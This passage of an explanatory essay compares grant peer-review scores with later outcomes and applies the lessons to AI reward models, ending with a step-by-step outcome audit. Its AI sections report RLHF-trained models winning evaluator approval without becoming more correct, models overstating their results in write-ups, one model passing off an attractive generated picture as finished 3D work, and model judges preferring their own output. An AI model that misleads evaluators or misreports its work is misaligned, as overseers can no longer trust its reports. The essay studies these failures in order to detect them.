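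The two papers mostly report the same relationship in different units. At 9.6 citations per percentile point, a ten-point difference comes to 96 citations, a third of the 291 that the average grant in the full data received. That average difference is bigger than Li and Agha's. But the standard deviation was 574 citations, so two grants with the same percentile usually differed by far more than 96. An explained share of 0.78% means a correlation of about 0.09, which puts 53% of pairs of grants in the right order. Li and Agha's figures imply a hardly better correlation of roughly 0.10 for the full data. A funder handing out thousands of grants would gain a good deal from the average difference, but it would be very little help to an applicant or programme officer comparing two proposals.

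This also means that range restriction does not explain the disagreement between the papers. Dropping the grants with percentiles worse than 20 should have lowered the correlation noticeably, but the relationship is steeper among the best scores, which roughly made up for the narrower range. Fang and colleagues suggested that Li and Agha's result was partly due to grants with percentiles worse than 40, which NIH would no longer fund. Nintil's blog review of grant peer review gives a good reason to doubt this. Li and Agha fitted each part of their curve separately, so grants at the poor end did not affect its slope at the good end.

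### Levels and logarithms

Clancy's best guess is that the papers differ because Fang and colleagues analysed raw citation counts, when logarithms suit such skewed data better. In raw counts, the step from 100 citations to 1,000 is ten times as large as the step from 10 to 100, while in logarithms the two steps are equal. A few highly cited grants can therefore dominate a correlation with raw counts. If citations followed a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithms form a bell curve) with Li and Agha's median of 116 and mean of 291, a correlation of 0.15 with the logarithms would shrink to about 0.09 with the raw counts.

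That explanation fits the weak correlation but not the AUC. The AUC depends only on the order of the grants, which taking logarithms does not change. An AUC of 0.54 also corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. Li and Agha did not take the logarithm of each grant's citations either. They used a Poisson regression, which estimates percentage differences in the average count, and highly cited grants raise that average a lot. So the choice between levels and logarithms probably explains less of this dispute than Clancy supposes.

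The choice between levels and logarithms matters more for deciding what counts as a good prediction. Suppose a safe project is certain to receive 100 citations, while a risky one has a 10% chance of 1,000 and otherwise gets 10. The risky project averages 109 citations, but its average logarithm (to base 10) is 1.2, compared with 2 for the safe one. A reviewer who preferred the safe project was therefore wrong if we analyze citations in levels, but right if we analyze them in logarithms.

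### What happens between the 3rd and 20th percentiles

Fang's team based its claim about this range partly on a test that had little chance of detecting a difference. They compared grants at each percentile with grants at neighbouring percentiles. With about 4,900 grants per percentile and a standard deviation of 574 citations, the difference between two neighbouring averages has a standard error of about 12 citations, which is larger than the 9.6-citation difference they were looking for. Even if citations fell steadily from the 3rd to the 20th percentile, a comparison of neighbouring percentiles would detect the drop only about one time in eight.

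The relationship in this range may well be weaker than at the top, since Li and Agha's curve flattens as scores get worse. But the reanalysis gives a slope only for the whole range from 0 to 20. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* finds "essentially no signal" between the 2nd and 20th percentiles, citing the AUC of 0.54, but that AUC includes the top 2%, so it does not measure the signal among the other grants.

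Fang and colleagues raise two other doubts about the correlation itself. The first is that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while paylines fell, so recent grants have both better percentiles and more citations for reasons unrelated to reviewers' skill. Li and Agha address this by comparing grants within the same study section and year, and the citation difference grew slightly when they did. The second doubt, which is harder to answer, is that grants with poor scores may produce less because they received less money. NIH tends to fund these applications late in the year and often cuts their budgets. Lindner and Nakamura found such cuts across NIH, and the cuts were larger for applications with worse scores.

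Clancy refers readers to Li and Agha's reply in the online comments on the reanalysis. Their original paper had argued from the steep part of the curve that reviewers have "considerable ability to discriminate among strong applications." That is true of averages and of the very best scores, but "considerable" is a generous description of a correlation near 0.1.

### Null results from single institutes

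Three studies of individual NIH institutes found no relationship between review scores and what funded projects produced. Jeremy Berg examined more than 400 renewal grants at the institute for general medical sciences. Narasimhan Danthi and colleagues examined 1,492 grants at the heart, lung and blood institute, and a team led by J. M. Doyle examined 1,755 at the mental health institute.

Sample size could explain Berg's result. If the true correlation is 0.09, a study of 400 grants has only about a 40% chance of detecting it. The two larger studies had over a 90% chance, so their results need another explanation. Gallo and Glisson (2018), in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, point out that both of these studies divided citations by the money spent. A later reanalysis of NIH data without that division found a moderate correlation.

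Dividing a project's output by its funding can hide a relationship between review scores and output in two ways. Suppose a well-scored project keeps its $1 million budget and produces ten papers, while a worse-scored one has its budget cut to $800,000 and produces eight. Both produce ten papers per million dollars, so the relationship disappears. That is the correct result if the budget cut caused the lower output. But large projects also tend to produce less per dollar than small ones, so if better-scored projects get more money, the division puts them at a disadvantage even when they are better. A developer who divides the usefulness of an AI's answer by its length or the computation it used has the same problem, and would do well to report results with and without the division.

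### What rejected proposals would have produced

None of these studies tracks the outcomes of most applications. In 2007 and 2008, NIH reviewed 39,337 new R01 applications through its central review office and funded 17.4% of them. Lindner and Nakamura show how such selection can weaken a correlation, using a test that the psychologist Robert Thorndike developed to select trainee pilots. Test scores correlated with success in training at 0.64 among all candidates, but at only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores. If the data followed a bell curve, selection alone would lower the correlation to about 0.34, so something else, perhaps chance in a small group, must have contributed.

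The same reasoning can make NIH scores look much more predictive. If citations kept falling at the same rate as scores worsened across all applications, funded or not, a correlation of 0.10 among funded grants would imply a correlation of a little under 0.3 for the whole pool. But the curve flattens well before the end of the funded range, and nobody knows its shape beyond that range.

The few poorly scored grants that NIH funded are a bad guide to how other poorly scored applications would have performed. About 15% of awards in Lindner and Nakamura's data went to applications that would not have been funded on scores alone. Staff picked these because they saw promise in them, then negotiated changes before funding them. Li and Agha found that among funded grants with percentiles worse than 50, about 1% of their sample, those with worse scores had more citations, probably because staff needed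 a very good reason to fund them.

Government stimulus money allowed a better comparison in 2009, when NIH spent $1.7 billion of it on projects that it would normally have turned down. Clancy summarises a study by Park, Lee and Kim (2015), who compared these with projects funded from the regular budget. Regular projects produced 13% more papers. A stimulus project's most-cited paper had 7% fewer citations, and its chance of producing a paper in the top 5% was 4%, compared with 7% for a regular project. Park, Lee and Kim also found a gap of 17.9% in papers per dollar, according to the passage that Nintil quotes, so adjusting for funding does not always remove the difference.

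The stimulus study compares regularly funded projects as a group with rejected projects that later received stimulus money. The regularly funded group includes the few proposals with outstanding scores, where reviewers seem to do best, so the result does not show that reviewers can tell a proposal just above the cutoff from one just below it. NIH also chose which rejected projects received the stimulus money.

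Journals offer another way around this problem, because authors usually publish rejected papers elsewhere. Clancy describes work by David Card and Stefano DellaVigna on about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Even among rejected papers, those with better reviews later received more citations, although the reviewers were judging finished papers rather than proposals. For grants, Danielle Li has tried something similar by looking for later articles whose titles resemble those of funded and unfunded applications.

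Gallo and Glisson collected 48 studies that compare review decisions or scores with some external measure. Of the 34 that compare funded with unfunded applicants, 31 found at least some predictive validity, as did ten of the 14 without an unfunded group. The higher rate in studies with unfunded applicants is not reassuring by itself, because many of them cannot separate the reviewers' foresight from the effect of the funding. Gallo and Glisson also note that many of the effects were small, which a count of positive results does not show.

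They re-examined 227 biomedical projects from a programme that had been studied before. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) had found a moderate correlation between the programme's review scores and citations. A third of the 227 projects had produced no publications. Their median score was 1.9 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, compared with 1.7 for the other projects.

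### Whether expertise makes scores more predictive

Most of this research uses a panel's combined score, so it cannot show which reviewers judged well. The Novo Nordisk Foundation gave researchers the individual scores that its committee members enter before they meet. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) analysed 16,636 of these evaluations, made by 72 reviewers on 5,769 proposals. To measure expertise, the researchers used a language model to compare each proposal's title and summary with the reviewer's own publications. Evaluations in the top quarter for similarity counted as expert. By this measure, one endocrinologist was an expert on treating pre-diabetes in obese patients but not on neuronal activity in brain disorders.

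Outcomes existed only for funded proposals, which accounted for 2,495 evaluations. The team corrected for this with a two-stage model that first estimates a proposal's chance of funding and then predicts its outcomes. Such a model needs a factor that affects funding but not outcomes, and the team used the number of applications a reviewer had to score that month. This would be a poor choice if busy months attracted different kinds of proposals, but the main finding held without the correction.

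Experts' scores predicted what projects would produce, but the scores of all reviewers taken together barely did. Proposals that an expert placed one fifth lower in the ranking produced about 18% fewer papers and 46% fewer citations. (The paper gives 20% and 63%, because it treats differences in logarithms as percentages.) For the other reviewers, the relationship between scores and output was not statistically significant. Having published in *Science* or *Nature* did not make a reviewer's scores more predictive, though it may have given them slightly more influence on funding.

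When Franzoni and colleagues treated expertise as a continuous scale, scores from a reviewer of average expertise also predicted all four outcomes, though less strongly than scores from more expert reviewers. The safer conclusion is that predictive power rises with expertise, rather than appearing only in the top quarter.

Franzoni and colleagues also found that experts made larger errors than other reviewers on average. Scores can be more predictive but less accurate, just as a thermometer that reads five degrees too high still shows which day was warmer. They measured error by comparing the fifth in which a reviewer placed a proposal with the fifth in which its results fell. Experts' low scores were closer to the results than non-experts' low scores, but their top scores were further off, and the projects tended to fall short of them. They suggest that experts may overrate the importance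 of their own fields or favour them strategically.

Both halves of that finding are weaker than they look. The evidence that experts' negative scores are accurate rests on only 14 evaluations in the two lowest fifths, all of projects that won funding despite the expert's doubts. The way the team measured error also makes some overshooting inevitable. Experts' scores placed 61% of the funded projects they evaluated in the top fifth of applications, but only a fifth of funded projects can be in the top fifth for results. A project's results can't exceed a top score, and they would fall two fifths below it on average if results were random. For citations, results fell 2.2 fifths below experts' top scores and 2.0 below non-experts'.

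The difference in predictive power seems most useful for choosing evaluators, but even that comes from data in which staff chose who reviewed what, so experts may have received proposals whose prospects were easier to judge. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) is a registered experiment designed to remove this doubt. It randomly assigns each reviewer a proposal close to their expertise or further from it, then compares their predictions of its impact with what the project produced. The plan called for at least 490 evaluations, with fieldwork from December 2025 to January 2026. The registry entry contains no results.

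### Proposals that are close to home, and proposals that are new

In a study published in 2016, Boudreau and three colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to medical research proposals to test how a reviewer's closeness to a proposal's field affects the score itself. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field and to highly novel ones. Small differences in intellectual distance moved scores by nearly one point, enough to reorder many of the proposals.

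At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, experts scored proposals slightly more generously than other reviewers did, whereas specialists in the 2016 experiment were harsher. The experiment is better evidence of how a reviewer's closeness to a proposal's field affects scores, because the foundation's staff may have sent experts stronger proposals. But the experiment did not track what the proposals went on to produce. Specialists may have been harsher because they saw real flaws, as Franzoni's finding on predictive power would suggest, or because they held work in their own field to an unreasonable standard. Either way, a funder that compares a specialist's 6 with a generalist's 7 is comparing scores on different scales, and a developer who pools ratings from annotators with different backgrounds has the same problem.

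The penalty for novelty is ambiguous in the same way. New ideas fail more often, so reviewers who expect less of them may be right about the typical project and still miss the rare success that makes up for the failures, as in the example of the safe and risky projects. Li and Agha see their results as evidence that reviewers are not biased against novelty, because scores predicted top papers better than they predicted total citations. A score one standard deviation worse went with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. But a highly cited paper isn't necessarily unusual, and the most unusual proposals may have been among those NIH rejected.

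Franzoni's team tested whether experts preferred novelty, since risky choices could have explained why their favourites fell short. The team found no such preference. This result and the earlier finding that novelty did not help applicants at the same foundation suggest that reviewers' errors there were unlikely to have come from taking risks on novel ideas.

### Citations as a measure of quality

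Every result so far depends on treating papers, citations or patents as a sign of quality. Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at NIH's review office, reject this approach. They argue that scientists cite papers that help them persuade readers, and that striking positive results attract more citations than equally relevant small or negative ones. Some studies with more than 1,000 citations have failed to replicate. In their view, neither a strong nor a weak correlation between scores and citations shows how well peer review works.

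Using several measures of what projects produce helps less than it seems to. Gallo and Glisson found that only a quarter of the 48 studies used more than one. Franzoni's team used four, including a count of attention in news and social media, but every pair correlated at 0.88 or more among the funded projects, so the four come close to being a single measure. Patents come from different people, mostly at private firms, and Li and Agha found that a one-standard-deviation worse score was associated with 14% fewer patents. But only about 10% of NIH grants lead directly to a patent.

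Some funders have asked a new panel to rate completed projects. Gallo and Glisson found two such studies, both of which concluded that the original reviews had predictive validity. The later panel has the advantage of knowing how the projects turned out, but it may share the earlier panel's tastes, in which case the study measures agreement between two sets of reviewers.

Although noise in citations makes reviewers look worse than they are, shared taste can have the opposite effect. If reviewers and the scientists who later cite the work both favour fashionable topics, scores will predict citations even if neither has much to do with quality. As an extreme example, if fashion explained 24% of the variation in an average of three reviews and 10% of the variation in citations, and the two had nothing else in common, they would correlate at √(0.24 × 0.10), or about 0.15. Li and Agha held the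 applicant's record constant, which removes much of the effect of fame but not the effect of fashion.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

Statisticians have a standard way to estimate how much random error has weakened a correlation, which they call the correction for attenuation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of scores × reliability of outcomes)

Suppose review scores correlate with citations at 0.15 and have a reliability of 0.49, the earlier figure for an average of three UK reviews. Suppose also that citations have a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half of their variation would recur if scientists carried out the same projects again. The corrected correlation is then 0.15 / √(0.49 × 0.5), or about 0.30.

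That figure describes how well the consensus of an enormous panel would predict an outcome free of luck. A funder with three reviewers should correct only for luck in the outcome, which gives 0.15 / √0.5, or about 0.21. The observed correlation corresponds to ordering 55% of pairs of projects correctly. If the outcome were free of luck, three reviewers would order 57% correctly and the enormous panel 60%.

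The corrected correlation depends heavily on the reliability of citations, which nobody knows well. If that reliability is 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.24, and if it is 0.2, the correlation rises to 0.48. The reliability of the scores must also come from the same set of works as the correlation. In the earlier example, the average of three reviews had a reliability of only 0.25 among the top fifth of applications. If the 0.15 came from a similarly narrow group, using 0.25 in place of 0.49 would raise the corrected figure to 0.42.

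The correction does not remove shared bias. In the example where fashion alone produced a correlation of 0.15, the formula would double it to 0.30, even though none of the correlation reflects quality. A developer who applies the correction to a reward model should therefore also report the observed correlation, and should have some reason to think that the outcome measure is not shaped by the same tastes as the evaluators' judgments.

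### Filtering and ranking

Boudreau's conclusion that peer review filters better than it ranks draws on a different kind of evidence, much of it from journals. Reviewers can apparently tell that a paper is bad without finding most of its errors. When reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* read an invented paper with deliberate errors, they named only a minority of the errors, but just 15 of the 203 reviews recommended acceptance. Reviewers for the *BMJ* named about two of eight planted errors on average, and many recommended rejection anyway.

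For grants, the argument relies more on reviewers' agreement about which proposals are weak, and reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Boudreau calls the pattern suggestive and says it may partly reflect how scoring systems work.

Li and Agha's results seem to contradict him, but their data covered only applications that had been funded. Among these, scores were most informative for the best applications, and once Li and Agha held applicants' records constant, they found no sign that reviewers helped to screen out research that hardly anyone cited. The worst applications never received money, so they could not produce the little-cited papers that would have shown that the screening worked. Li and Agha therefore tested whether reviewers can spot the weaker projects among those good enough to fund, which is closer to ranking than to screening. Reviewers do seem able to do some ranking at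 the very top, though with a correlation of about 0.1, most of the order is due to chance or to things that nobody could have foreseen.

Peer review that works on average can still reject the best work. Clancy describes a study of submissions to three leading medical journals, which rejected the 14 papers that were later cited most. These mistakes could be detected because other journals published the papers. But a project that never gets funding may never be carried out, and then the funder can't find out what it would have produced.

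## Checking approval of AI outputs against later results

Unlike funders, AI developers can often find out how good low-scoring work is, because they can run a program, check an answer or carry out a plan whatever its score. But this is expensive for anything as open-ended as a research proposal, and few teams have done it.

### Research ideas before and after execution

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) is the closest AI counterpart to a grant outcome study. It builds on their earlier experiment, in which 49 researchers and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed project ideas on the same seven topics. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting a language model and had to be feasible within three months. Seventy-nine experts scored them without knowing which came from the AI system.

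For the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. People had written 19 of the ideas, and the AI system had written 24. The team assigned ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics, so nobody could pick the most promising one. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours each on average, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts, who again did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code. At the rates the team paid, labour alone cost about $123,000, or nearly $2,900 per idea.

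The table shows average scores on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is better. For effectiveness, before execution the reviewers guessed how well the method would work, and afterwards they rated the actual results.

| | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.91 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 4.48 |
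| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.83 | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 4.60 | 3.41 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. The AI ideas' overall score fell by 1.98 points, and the human ideas' by 0.63. The AI ideas' initial leads were statistically significant, as were the differences between the two groups' drops (p-values from 0.001 to 0.025).

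The human ideas' lead after execution is less certain. If each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, human ideas scored significantly higher on every measure except novelty. But reviews of the same project aren't independent, since they all reflect one idea and one person's work on it. When Si and colleagues counted each project once, none of the differences after execution was significant. So although the study is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their advantage, it only weakly supports the conclusion that the human ideas were better.

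By most of the study's measures, the AI and human ideas were carried out similarly, but worse execution of the AI ideas remains a possible explanation. The researchers made an average of 3.1 changes to each AI idea and 2.9 to each human one, and reviewers rated the finished papers as almost equally faithful to the original plans. Code quality was the same. The researchers who carried out AI ideas knew their topics slightly better but worked 19 fewer hours on average, and the study can't show whether more hours would have helped.

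The AI system was worse at planning experiments that fitted the budget. Six of its ideas called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to evaluate the results, and the researchers replaced these evaluations with automatic ones. For one of these ideas, a reviewer had said the work with native speakers could be a "major contribution", and a later reviewer criticised the paper for lacking a manual evaluation. Leaving out the six ideas made the average drop for AI ideas slightly larger, so these changes do not explain the drop.

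Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. It doesn't explain the drop either, because the team assigned ideas at random instead of picking the AI ideas with the best scores.

Si and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the information reviewers had. People who reviewed the ideas often assumed that the experiments would succeed. Almost everyone who reviewed the papers discussed how well the method had worked, and these reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. This explains why scores might fall, but scores for the human ideas fell much less under the same stricter review. The AI ideas' initial scores may have depended more on results that nobody had yet obtained. If so, the first reviewers shared a bias that a reward model trained on their scores would learn.

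The study also measured how well an idea's score before execution predicted its score afterwards. For overall scores, the correlation was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. With so few projects, the 95% intervals are wide, at about −0.48 to 0.32 for AI ideas and −0.32 to 0.57 for human ideas. The data are therefore consistent with no correlation, the correlation of about 0.1 found for NIH grants, or a stronger one. A study would need about 194 executed ideas to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, and would cost about $560,000 at the same rates.

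The scores given after execution are still a form of approval, though from better-informed reviewers. The effectiveness rating comes closest to measuring results directly, and reviewers' guesses predicted it poorly, with correlations of 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas.

### Newer models and untested ideas

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer systems have done better in at least one test that used results instead of reviews. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception and sycophancy. On public benchmarks, the best AI methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The AI methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used. But the agents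 could revise a method after seeing its score, so the test shows that they can improve ideas with feedback, not that their ideas work the first time.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, so an evaluator who read nothing else would have rated the work too highly.

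Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, paired each of 26 research ideas that researchers had carried out with a rewritten version that nobody had tried. A judge that read only the text rated the untested version higher in ten pairs, and giving the judge access to other papers did not prevent this. With only 26 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to three fifths, so the judge may have done no better than chance. Some of those ten ratings may also have been correct, since some of the rewrites might have worked.

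### When approval rises and correctness does not

In Si's study, people judged the output of a model that wasn't trained on their scores. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when developers do train a model on approval. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method described at the start.

The team used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct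 decisions.

The team trained two policies for the reading task, one with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena users and the other with a reward model made for the task. Training raised approval in every setting but barely changed correctness.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
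|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators judging the second policy were wrong more than half the time, so they would have done better by guessing between the two possible answers. They took as much care after the model's training as before it, using their full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the programs written after training. Those programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test that an evaluator wrote.

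The programming reward shows why it is risky to choose a training target by how well it agrees with people's judgments. The reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests available, because a trial had shown that evaluators mostly wrote simple tests. It correlated with evaluators' judgments at 0.59, almost as closely as two evaluators' judgments correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with evaluators' judgments at only 0.49, so a developer who picked the measure that best matched those judgments would have chosen the easy tests over correctness.

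Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, arguing that major bugs may have caused much of the effect. Their longer account, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reports that during training the policy received only the first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) of stories that averaged about 5,000, so it usually could not have found the answer. The reward model received none of the story and could only score how convincing an argument sounded. When the researchers reran the training, the policy gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

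They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy that could read it, and let that policy reason step by step. Correctness now rose with the reward. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, correctness was much lower but still did not fall as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains a large part of the original result but not all of it.

Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators. The reward in the programming task did not depend on a story, although the training code had also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. Wen's team replied that many developers shorten texts this way, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check a long source.

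The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. It better supports the narrower claim that when evaluators cannot see what makes an answer correct, training on their approval can raise approval without making answers more accurate. Grant reviewers are in that position, as are annotators who judge a long technical answer in a few minutes.

Newer models can also produce work that looks better than it is. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a task that called for a 3D model of a bathroom and a picture rendered from it. GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed, untextured 3D model and an attractive picture it had made with an image generator. Anyone who judged the work by the picture would have overrated it. We can't tell from a single case how common this is or whether training on approval caused it, but the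 case shows why a checker should open the files.

### Reward model accuracy and policy quality

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people chose. But they want a good policy, and they can only find out whether a reward model produces one by training a policy with it. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for nine reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*.

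The team had one policy, Llama 3.1 8B, write 16 answers to each of 8,000 requests. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest and marked another as rejected. The team trained a separate copy of the policy on each reward model's pairs, then put all nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes comparing answers without knowing which model had written them.

The best reward model raised the policy's rating from 1178 to 1216, which means users would prefer the new version about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models left the policy with a slightly lower rating, but those differences were within the margin of error.

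Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted these ratings better than the other measures Frick and colleagues tried. The correlation was strongest, at about 0.8, when they gave most weight to the types of request on which a reward model did worst. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. A reward model's ability to rank 20 existing language models in the right order was almost useless for predicting how the policy trained with it would perform.

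These correlations are uncertain. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.96. The team also compared many measures, so the highest correlations are probably partly due to chance. Scores on RewardBench, an older test, correlated negatively with the final ratings, but the team had chosen reward models that already did well on it. This is another case of range restriction, so RewardBench might still separate good reward models from bad ones.

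The final ratings are also votes, so the study shows that a reward model that predicts approval tends to produce a policy that people approve of. It doesn't show whether that policy's answers are correct. Of the nine reward models, the one that predicted human preferences most accurately chose the correct answer over a wrong one 69% of the time on average across five benchmarks. Another, Nemotron-4-340B, did so only 49% of the time on programming problems, about the same as guessing. When Frick's team adjusted the votes for style, the measures based on human preference predicted the votes slightly less well, while those based on correctness predicted them as well as before.

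*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that accuracy has another limitation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of three answers. Reward model X scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, from worst to best, so its accuracy is perfect. Reward model Y scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, which puts the best two in the wrong order, so it gets only two of the three pairs right.

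In the kind of training that Razin's team used, an answer becomes more or less probable depending on how far its reward is above or below the average. The worst answer's reward is 0.01 below average under X and 0.5 below under Y, so training with Y pushes its probability down 50 times as strongly. Training with X will move the policy in the right direction, but very slowly.

Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn from the policy:

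reward variance = ½ × average of (r(A) − r(B))²

They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise the variance without adding information, so they put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

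In the main experiment, an existing reward model stood in for people's true preferences, and the team trained other reward models to predict its output. They trained some on pairs of the policy's own answers and others on pairs written by other models. The team also built a reward model with perfect accuracy but little variance by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
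|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned half from each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned only from other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with small gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one learned model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, though, the policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner, and some may get worse, because they start to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Accuracy therefore still matters. Variance and accuracy together predicted early improvement better (a correlation of 0.94) than variance alone (0.83), although these figures come from only a handful of models.

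The table also shows that a standard test set can be misleading. The reward model trained only on other models' answers did well on those but was the least accurate on the policy's own answers, and training the policy with it worked poorly. Razin's team also found that the best reward model for one policy was not always the best for another. A developer should therefore measure both accuracy and variance on answers from the policy that the reward model will train.

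This problem affects grant scores less. A funder that funds the top fifth of applications needs only their ranking, however close the scores are. The same is true of a developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of several finished answers.

### Models as judges of their own work

A recent comparison by Epoch AI gives developers a reason for caution about having a model check outcomes to save people's time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models that attempted tasks from Epoch's own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks, which include designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and no model met it on any task.

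In the research tasks, the models preferred their own output to better human work. If a developer used such a model to label preference pairs or check outcomes, the labels would treat the model's own style as quality, and a policy that wrote in that style would appear to improve. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which more capable models were no less prone to this self-preference, and sometimes more prone, so waiting for better models may not solve the problem.

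GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch's index of automatic benchmark results, but when people graded the work tasks by hand, Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%. The comparison is small, since an earlier round used 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders also judged the work by their own employer's standards, which other organisations may not share.

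The Center for AI Safety tried to automate its grading with an agent that opens each file in a real application and inspects it as a client would, but concluded that human judges are still necessary.

### An outcome audit

A developer can apply the lessons of these studies by checking a reward model's scores against outcomes. The steps below are for answers that someone can mark as correct or incorrect.

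1. Decide what counts as a good outcome before looking at any scores. For a program, this could be a set of tests that the policy has never seen, and for a factual answer, an expert's comparison with the sources. Another overall rating is a weaker choice, because the second group of raters may share the first group's tastes.

2. Draw answers from the whole range of scores. For example, have the current policy write 20 answers to each of 200 requests, sort each request's answers into five bands by predicted score, and pick two at random from every band. Ranking answers within a request matters because the reward model learned from such comparisons, so its scores for different requests may not be comparable. The low bands matter because they show whether the model is rejecting good work.

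3. Check or carry out all 2,000 answers. Remove the scores and the name of the model, shuffle the answers, and give the checkers more time than the original evaluators had. If someone has to carry out a plan first, hide its score from that person too, since people may work harder on a plan they expect to succeed.

4. Have a second person check a random tenth of the answers independently, to estimate how reliable the outcomes are.

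5. Report the results for each band as well as overall. In the invented results below, a mixed pair is two answers to the same request, one correct and one incorrect, from the same band.

| Band of predicted score | Correct answers | Mixed pairs in which the correct answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 22% | 57% |
| Second fifth | 41% | 55% |
| Middle fifth | 58% | 54% |
| Fourth fifth | 70% | 52% |
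| Top fifth | 71% | 50% |

If the requests are equally difficult, this reward model scores the correct answer higher in about 73% of all mixed pairs, including pairs from different bands. It filters out bad answers well, but answers in the top band are hardly more likely to be correct than those in the fourth, so training the policy to move from the fourth band to the top would achieve very little.

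The figures in the last column would be fairly low even for a good reward model, because answers within a band have similar scores. They are also imprecise. Only about 82 of the 200 pairs in the top band would be mixed, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A developer who can afford more checks should add them to the top band, where most of a trained policy's answers will fall, and then weight each band properly in the overall figure.

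6. Repeat the audit after training, with new answers from the trained policy. Wen's team compared how often people accepted wrong answers before and after training, using only questions that both versions of the policy had got wrong, and a developer can do the same with the reward model's scores. If wrong answers now score higher than wrong answers did before, some of the rise in predicted approval is not a rise in quality.

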